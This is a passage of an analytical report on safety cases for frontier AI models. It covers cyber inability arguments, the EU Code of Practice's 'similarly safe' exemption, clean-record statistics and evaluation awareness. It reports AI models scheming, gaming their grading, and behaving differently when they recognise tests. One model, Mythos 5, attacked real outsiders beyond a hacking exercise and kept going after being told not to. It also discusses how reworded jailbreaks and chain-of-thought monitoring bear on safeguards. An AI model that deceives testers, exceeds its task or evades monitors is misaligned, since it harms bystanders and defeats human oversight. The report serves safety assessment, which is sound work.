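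Safeguards also have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them, which the reactor's temperature sensor did not. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and a separate monitor blocks 99% of those that the model would answer. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 10,000 gets through. But attackers can reword a request until it works and then reuse that wording, so the average over ordinary requests is a poor guide to their chances of success.

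A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not do the harm even though it could. The evidence comes mainly from tests that give the model a chance to cheat, deceive or disobey. Feakins and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research that a training method could cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Even after that improvement, a model that met similar situations 1,000 times a day could scheme up to ten times a day. The argument also depends on the model behaving in use as it does in tests, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested.

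Developers also argue that containment and monitoring would limit the damage even if a model did try to cause harm.

### A cyber inability argument, step by step

xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) contains a short example of an inability argument. According to xAI, outside tests showed that the model's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack was still "below the level of a human professional". Taking its safeguards into account as well, xAI concluded that Grok 4 presented a low risk of malicious use.

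A full inability argument needs more steps than this. It might look as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use the model to cause serious harm only in certain listed ways | Past attacks; advice from security experts | The list is complete |
| A model that could help in any of these ways could also do certain test tasks | Experts' comparison of the tasks with real attacks | The tasks are no harder than the real attacks |
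| The model cannot do the tasks | Test results | The testers ran enough attempts and scored them correctly |
| Attackers could not get better results than the testers did | The testers' tools, budget and methods | Nobody finds a better method after release |
| Releasing the model will therefore not make serious cyberattacks much more likely | The four claims above | The model, its tools and its users' access stay the same |

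The second claim reverses the engineering habit of making tests harsher than real use. If a submersible's hull survives a test harsher than a real dive, it should survive the dive too. An inability argument relies on the model failing the test, so the test should be easier than a real attack. A model might fail to break into an exceptionally well-defended simulated network and still be able to break into most real ones.

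The Grok 4 result mainly supports the third claim. It does not show that a model must match a professional to be dangerous, since a much weaker assistant might still help a novice. It also does not cover an expert who uses the model for only one stage of an attack. xAI itself described Grok 4's general cyber knowledge and exploitation abilities as a significant step up from its earlier models.

Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a template for cyber inability arguments, written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

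Even the third claim is harder to establish than it looks. If a model fails in all 30 attempts to attack a simulated network, testers can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule for a clean record, only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 10%. If the true chance were 5%, the model would still have a 21% chance of failing all 30 attempts, but an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To show that such an attacker has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 2,800 failures in a row. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and equally difficult.

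Testers can learn more from each run by recording how far the model gets. A better tool or a few more attempts might change the result for a model that regularly reaches the ninth of ten stages, but probably not for one that never completes the first.

Developers of some of the leading models can no longer argue that their models are incapable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

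AISI reported in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test was made easier by the lack of active defenders, the removal of the models' safeguards and a setup error that gave them extra starting access. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network. Sol's failures could have supported an inability argument for Sol, but OpenAI can't make that argument for Astra. Its argument about cyber misuse of Astra has to rest on safeguards, which OpenAI says must be stronger than those for its earlier models.

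### The first sketches

Safety cases for frontier models are a recent idea. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues, several of them at GovAI, proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy. By development they meant design, training, fine-tuning and the addition of safeguards. The proposal was tentative, and they acknowledged "little clarity on what frontier AI safety cases would look like".

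AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers wrote the cyber inability template and a sketch of a case for controlling a model that might be untrustworthy. They chose the words "template" and "sketch" because the documents were meant to show what such a case might contain. No regulator had asked for them, and there was no agreement on the notation or even on a case's main claim.

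Feakins and colleagues report that, when they wrote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies. The companies had quickly adopted the idea from research, before anyone had much experience writing a complete case for a real model.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has gone furthest in adopting the term "safety case". Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI published the proposal during a pause in training its most capable models. The proposal's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend.

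OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. So it does not claim that its present documents meet that standard.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, introduces safety cases for a model's whole life. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The case for each stage has to cover different risks. During research the main concern is what the model itself might do, while public release adds misuse by a very large number of people.

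Review is mostly internal under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development too. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

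Outsiders are now getting more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the November document, announced that four organisations that study or test AI models (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work on site, can talk to employees, and have agreed procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Charnock and colleagues had argued in a GovAI paper that September that this kind of assessment can go deeper where risks depend on a company's internal systems and practices. For example, a tester with access only to the finished model would struggle to check whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts.

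### Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) contains all three forms of argument, although Google doesn't present it as a safety case. It assesses whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each area, Google describes how harm might occur, compares the model with a "critical capability level" at which the risk would become severe, and includes independent testing.

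The report then describes how Google tests its safeguards against misuse. The tests measure how much harmful activity the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them). The coverage tests deal with cybersecurity and CBRN, and the jailbreak tests deal with cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm.

A long part on loss of control covers harm that the model might cause without a malicious user. It includes an alignment assessment, which covers whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test results support a trustworthiness argument, but only for the kinds of temptation that the testers thought of.

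Google also found that AI was not significantly speeding up its AI research from end to end, and that humans were still involved even where parts of the work were automated. According to Decrypt (October 2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published by The News International on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both can be true, because AI can contribute a lot without making the whole process much faster. Together they suggest that Google will need to check its finding again for each new model. It had released more models in the meantime.

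Google lists the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment in a separate section. Boeing's assessment of the 787 battery had no such list, and reviewers failed to notice that it assumed thermal runaway would stay in one cell. A written assumption may still be wrong, but reviewers can find it and ask for it to be tested.

Google's approach to loss of control has developed quickly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment, because its capability levels for that risk were exploratory. Two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the approach to misalignment as exploratory. Without a criterion, a developer can describe its evidence but can't show that the risk is acceptable. The Argon report assesses loss of control against capability levels, as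 it does for misuse.

### Anthropic

Anthropic calls its equivalent documents risk reports. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions, such as sabotage, would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. The argument relied on both trustworthiness and inability. Anthropic thought the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

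METR reviewed the report, as did an internal Anthropic team whose job is to challenge the company's alignment work. Anthropic published both reviews with a redacted version of the report. METR's review differs from the outside testing that xAI and Google describe, because testers supply evidence about the model, whereas METR examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. In the table above, testers contribute mainly to the third and fourth claims, while a reviewer of the whole argument can question all five.

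Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require this kind of argument, so nothing depended on the result. It described the report as practice for later models. The evidence was also two months old when Anthropic finished the report in October 2025. That delay matters little for a model that stays the same, unless people keep finding new ways to use it.

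### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require a safety case. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the act lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it with the supporting evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify the disclosures. Its main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. The act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and New York's does not require a safety case either.

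Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, which does not mention safety cases. Those who sign the code agree to write a report on each model that justifies in detail why its systemic risks are acceptable, and to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These commitments cover most of what a safety case does, though the code lets developers do less for a model that is similar enough to an earlier one.

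In May 2026 OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, meant to cover both the Californian act and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around oversight. OpenAI said that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required, but a company can drop such practices more easily than legal duties.

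Britain has required safety cases by law in several industries for decades, but it has not extended that requirement to frontier models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute wants to work with developers on shared practices that might later inform formal standards, and that it does not want to impose requirements on them.

### The criticism from York

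Some safety engineers have objected to how AI researchers adopted their method. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argued that most safety cases for frontier models used the name but omitted much of the practice. Researchers justify using safety cases by citing their success in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that justification doesn't apply if they don't use those industries' methods.

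Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly assess whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas in established practice a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. An AI developer should likewise have to explain what it did about each hazard when choosing the training data, during training, before release and afterwards.

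The aircraft comparison is limited because nobody can calculate how a model will behave from its training data, as engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear from its design. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft, and the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. But the York researchers are right that some hazards arise before release. AISI wrote in October 2026 that risks were now emerging during development, and OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before training continues is a step toward what the researchers want.

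Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI safety cases choose their hazards. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework influenced much of the later work, considered only catastrophes involving thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. An AI developer that logs only potential catastrophes may miss minor precursors like the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

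AISI researchers suggested that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, because a powerful and poorly understood system depends more on the people who manage it. The Nimrod and Titan cases support this view.

Their own proposal uses standard tools such as a hazard log, which lists each hazard and the person responsible for dealing with it. In one example, a developer cannot remove all information relevant to CBRN weapons from its training data. It therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, adds a second method that has the model reason about its safety rules, and names someone to accept the remaining risk. This makes the decisions easy to trace, but the example has no figures for how much risk each measure removes, so whoever accepts the remaining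 risk would have to guess its size.

The proposal is weakest on the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if a release carried even a negligible chance of human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest the ALARP principle, which weighs a further reduction in risk against its cost. That comparison requires an estimate of the harm, unless the harm really is infinite, in which case no cost is too high.

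Some AI researchers distrust safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues discuss one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that writing safety cases is bad for a developer's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Haddon-Cave had similarly criticised authors who set out to prove an aircraft safe instead of asking why it might not be. As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Their correction of the history is fair, but it doesn't show that a written counter-argument wouldn't help. A reviewer told to argue that one hot cell could set fire to the next might have asked for the 787 battery's nail test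 to be repeated at 70°C.

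## Can one model's record vouch for the next?

A new frontier model usually has a predecessor that millions of people have used, and its developer may argue that the new model is no riskier than the old one. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives this argument a formal role. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models.

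### What Appendix 2 requires

Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines a "safe reference model" and a "similarly safe or safer model". A developer claims each status for one systemic risk at a time. Four such risks are always in scope: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A new model could therefore qualify as similarly safe or safer for CBRN weapons but not for cyberattacks.

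An earlier model can serve as a safe reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. Otherwise, its developer must have completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the earlier model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted if the developer built both models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
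- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
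- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do everything it had skipped.

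| Duty | Effect of "similarly safe or safer" status |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | Not required for that risk |
| Outside evaluators get free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| The AI Office gets an updated report every six months on the developer's most capable models | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
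| The developer publishes a summary of its report on the model | Not required |
| The developer publishes a summary of its safety framework | Not required if all its models have the status |

The developer must still evaluate the model itself, monitor it after release, report serious incidents, and justify the status in its report to the AI Office. Two of the three conditions for the new model depend on what its developer knows or foresees. The Future of Life Institute (2025) therefore overstates what the conditions require when it describes the models that can skip outside evaluation as "already proven comparably safe".

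### Compared with a railway's reference system

European railway law requires a reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use and to still qualify for approval. Appendix 2 has no equivalent of either requirement. A model released on 9 July 2025 would have met Appendix 2's first condition after one day of use, even if nobody had ever assessed it. A later model can become a reference without any use, because the other way to meet that condition depends on an assessment and on a report that the AI Office has received but need not have approved.

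A railway company has to show that each deviation from the reference system is at least as safe, and an independent assessor checks the comparison. Under the Code, an AI developer needs only to know of no difference that matters. If its comparison succeeds, the developer does not have to bring in outside evaluators, who might have found a difference it missed.

Small increases could also add up. Appendix 2 does not expressly stop a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one, once its developer has completed the assessment that still applies to it. If each of ten successive models scored 2% higher than the last, and each developer dismissed the gain as minor, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original reference. The railway regulation requires companies to consider recent small changes together. The AI Office could read the same requirement into the Code,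 which requires every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose, but it would first have to notice that the increases were accumulating.

The Code has a good defence against part of this criticism. In July 2025 no model had been through its assessment, so the first reference models had to be ones that had not been assessed. Models from before that date also become less useful as references over time, because a new model can use one only if it is hardly more capable. A developer cannot use a model from early 2025 as the reference for a frontier model from late 2026. If somebody discovers that the old model is dangerous, it stops being a safe reference, and the developer is not allowed to wait six months to deal with a risk it now considers unacceptable.

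The exemption also has a sensible purpose. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, imagines a developer that trains three sizes of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it gives the other two similar safeguards, it can spend most of its effort on Opus. Outside evaluators are scarce. The experts who led the drafting warned, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold for these rules.

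This defence works best for risks that depend on capability. If Opus cannot help someone build a weapon, Haiku probably cannot either. But a small model may be easier to talk out of its safety training than a large one, and a less capable model is not necessarily more honest. Low benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety for loss of control and manipulation, where the case depends more on the third condition.

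The developer also decides, at least at first, what counts as "minor" or "material". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers still partly define the terms on which the AI Office judges them. An earlier draft of the Code made it easier for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the later changes.

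Appendix 2 seems unchanged since 2025. At the start of August 2026, the Commission's page on the Code mentioned no amended version, although the lead drafters had asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years. Later guidance dealt with other matters. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who in a company is responsible for managing risk.

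The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can now question a claim of similar safety or run its own tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

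### "No riskier than what is already available"

Developers also make this kind of argument outside the Code. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Its researchers explained part of the reasoning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Because outsiders could retrain the model, the researchers first retrained it themselves to make it as capable as they could at tasks related to biological threats and at hacking exercises.

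The resulting version performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a model available only through the company's own services, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other downloadable models, it might have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

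Retraining the model for the worst case was a much better test than running benchmarks on the version that OpenAI meant to publish. But the comparison with o3 relies on o3's assessment, and o3's record of use could have added little. People used o3 where OpenAI could watch for misuse and withdraw access, but OpenAI can do neither with downloaded weights. Under Appendix 2, that difference in safeguards would count against treating the two models as similarly safe.

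The comparison with other downloadable models assesses marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. It can be correct even if the existing models are dangerous, so it does not show that the total risk is acceptable. If every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the best one available, the total risk can grow a great deal even though each release adds little.

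One clause of the Code uses marginal risk more convincingly. It exempts developers from protecting a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. A thief would gain little, however safe or dangerous the downloadable model is. The clause still needs careful reading, because a model can be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to change their approach if a competitor releases a dangerous model. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has such a clause, with conditions. The AI Office stressed at a July 2026 meeting with signatories that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

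### A predecessor's record and the four conditions

Under industrial standards, a developer who wanted to rely on how an earlier model behaved in use would have to address design stability, the operating profile, failure reporting and exposure.

**Stable design** is the hardest condition to satisfy. An engineer who updates a sensor's software can list the changed lines and work out what they affect, but training a new model may change every weight, and nobody can tell from those changes which behaviours will differ. Even one model's record covers several designs, because developers keep training models after release and give them new tools. The Code therefore requires comparisons between single versions of models, so if a record covers five versions, only part of it belongs to each.

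The **operating profile** changes because the new model is better. If the old model could work unattended for ten minutes, people gave it ten-minute tasks and checked the results. If its successor can work for a day, they will give it a day's work and access to more of their systems. The old record contains few examples of this kind of use, which may be where the new hazards are. Use can also change when the new model is smaller and cheaper, because far more people may use it, and with less supervision.

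Failure reporting is better organised than it was. Signatories have to look for serious incidents in sources such as user reports, police reports and the press, and they must keep track of near misses. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. But those deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they never start for harms that nobody connects to the model.

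A regulator may also learn late about harms that the developer knows of. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to a Chinese news report on the start of enforcement (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

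A popular model can be used more times in a week than most industrial components are in their lifetime, so the exposure condition seems easy to meet. But the value of that use as evidence depends on how many of the harms people notice.

### A clean record when most harms go unnoticed

Suppose that each session with a model causes a certain type of harm with probability p, and that someone notices each harm, and traces it to the model, with probability d. A session then leads to a noticed harm with probability p × d. By the rule for a clean record, a developer that has noticed no harm in n independent sessions can claim, with 95% confidence, only that

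p < 3 ÷ (n × d).

The following illustration uses invented values of d and assumes a billion sessions with no harm noticed:

| Type of harm | Chance of noticing each case | 95% bound on the rate | Cases that could have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deletes a user's files | 1 in 2 | 6 per billion sessions | 6 |
| It gives medical advice that does damage months later | 1 in 100 | 300 per billion | 300 |
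| It leaves a subtle security flaw in a program | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 per billion | 30,000 |

The figures in the last column are 3 ÷ d, so they do not depend on the number of sessions. Ten billion clean sessions would make the bound on the rate ten times lower, but the same number of cases could have gone unnoticed. This may not matter much if the harm is tolerable at a low rate, but if even one case is unacceptable, a larger clean record gives little reassurance unless d is high.

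Heavy use gives good evidence about harms that are common and easy to see. If a model deleted files in one session in a million, a billion sessions would produce about 1,000 cases, and even a poor reporting system would pick up some of them. But the chance of detecting a delayed harm starts near zero and rises with time. A developer that releases a successor after three months won't yet have seen the harm from advice that takes six months to do damage.

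Some harms are also rare because few people attempt them. If one session in ten million involves a skilled attacker seriously trying to bring down a power grid, a billion sessions contain only 100 such attempts. Even if someone would notice every success, 100 attempts with no known success show only that each attempt has less than about a 3% chance of succeeding. If someone would notice only one success in ten, that limit rises to about 30%.

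Attackers also violate the assumptions that sessions are independent and that the failure rate is constant, because they reuse and share wording that works. A safeguard can work for a year and then fail thousands of times in a week, much as every copy of the leap-day program would fail on the same date. Attackers can also practise on the old model and use what they learn against the new one, so the old model's long use may make the new one less safe in this respect.

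Developers can raise d by looking for harms instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose reviewers examine a random million of the billion sessions carefully enough to recognise 90% of the security flaws. If they find none, the bound is about 3.3 per million sessions, a ninth of the 30 per million that the whole unexamined record supports. Privacy limits how much developers can review, and they cannot review sessions at all when people run models on their own computers. In July 2026, the AI Office and signatories discussed how information from real use could complement tests before release. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that outsiders can see little of how developers monitor and respond to biological risks.

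All these bounds apply to the old model. As with a new version of a driverless car, they help only as far as the assessor can justify believing that the successor is no worse. For a more capable model, that is what the safety argument is supposed to establish.

### Mythos Preview, then Fable

Anthropic's 2026 releases show another way to gather evidence. In April the company restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to secure their own software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

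The restricted stage gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before similar abilities became widely available. This made the second stage safer regardless of what anyone learned from the first. The restricted stage also gave the model to security specialists, who are more likely than ordinary users to recognise a dangerous action and report it. In the formula, n was small but d was probably high.

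The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These findings can help developers decide which safeguards the general release needs.

Two months of cooperative use is much weaker evidence that Fable's safeguards work. Organisations testing their own software had permission to do so, so they had little reason to disguise their requests as a criminal would. When the safeguards send a request to the weaker model, Anthropic has a strong argument that the answer is no riskier than what that model could already provide. The remaining danger is in requests that the safeguards should send to the weaker model but don't, and the two months provide hardly any information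 about how often attackers can cause this.

The change of scale matters too. Suppose a restricted stage produces five million sessions without a noticed harm, and the specialists would notice half of all harms. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is then 1.2 per million sessions. If general use brings 100 million sessions a day, the restricted record would be consistent with up to 120 harms a day, even if the new users behaved like the old ones. Confidence bootstrapping, which uses a good record to justify a somewhat longer period of operation, would allow much smaller steps than this, and only for the same system in the same use.

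A developer can learn more from a staged release if each stage adds one new condition. It might first pay skilled outsiders to attack the planned safeguards, then admit a limited number of ordinary users and watch for new methods of attack before admitting more. The Code's examples of safety measures include staged release, starting with vetted users and expanding access based on monitoring. The early stages also need assessing, because vetted users may get a model with fewer restrictions. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have focused on standard releases and covered such trusted-access programmes less consistently.

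## Which failures of evidence would recur in safety cases for frontier models?

The accident reviews describe four faults in evidence that could also weaken a safety case for a frontier model. Test conditions differed from those in service, nobody checked that the people expected to catch a failure could do so, the system changed after its assessment, and a precise figure rested on very little data. Some of the remedies are cheaper for software than for aircraft.

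### Tests unlike service

The 787 battery's nail test missed the fire hazard because the battery was cooler than it could get in service and had no ground connection. A test of a frontier model can also differ from service because the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than usual, do badly on purpose to look less capable, or misbehave because it treats the consequences as imaginary.

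One way to measure this ability is to show a model records of tests and of real use and ask which is which. A common score is the chance that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tried nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts, and the best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which cites that result, tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores do not show a trend over time. But in *EvalDetectBench*, the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

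These scores show what models can do when asked, not how often they consider unprompted that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. Those scenarios matter most for a trustworthiness argument. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being in a test so often.

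Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Sonnet 4.5 by altering the model's internal activity, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The effect seems to vary from model to model, so a developer can't settle the question for its own model by citing research on others.

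UK AISI had this problem when it investigated one of its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

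To find out whether this was a one-off, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target. They counted the runs in which a model tried to attack somebody else:

| Model | Runs | Attacked an outsider | Main reason given for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
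| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but their outputs also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not separate the effect of better alignment from that of recognising the test. A safety case that cited only the falling attack rates would omit the main reason to doubt them.

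The investigation also showed that a model's answers can fail to predict what it does. The researchers replayed the July run with simulated tools, adding up to 16 statements making clear that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs when allowed to resume the task. It still did so in three of 25 runs after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack. Direct questioning thus has a weakness similar to that of Boeing's simulator test of MCAS, which left out the alarms. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

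The battery test made the product look safer than it was, but a test of a model can err in either direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case the 32% figure overstates how often it would attack in service. But models also mistake real situations for simulations. In July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and OpenAI has found signs of the same mistake in 0.76% of its internal real-world traffic. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

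Developers can reduce the difference between tests and service by building tests from real use. In a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that such conversations keep traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies, even after testers replace the last nine messages, so they advise using conversations with models from the same family as the new one. They also want developers to publish a measure of evaluation awareness beside each safety result. Reviewers can use the measure to judge how far to trust the result, though it doesn't correct the result itself.

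### An untested assumption about who will catch the fault

Boeing accepted a single sensor for MCAS because it expected pilots to counter a false activation within about four seconds, though no study supported that figure. Safety cases for frontier models make a comparable assumption when they rely on a person or a second model to notice misconduct. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of cheating or sabotage, but this works only if the reasoning reveals the misconduct.

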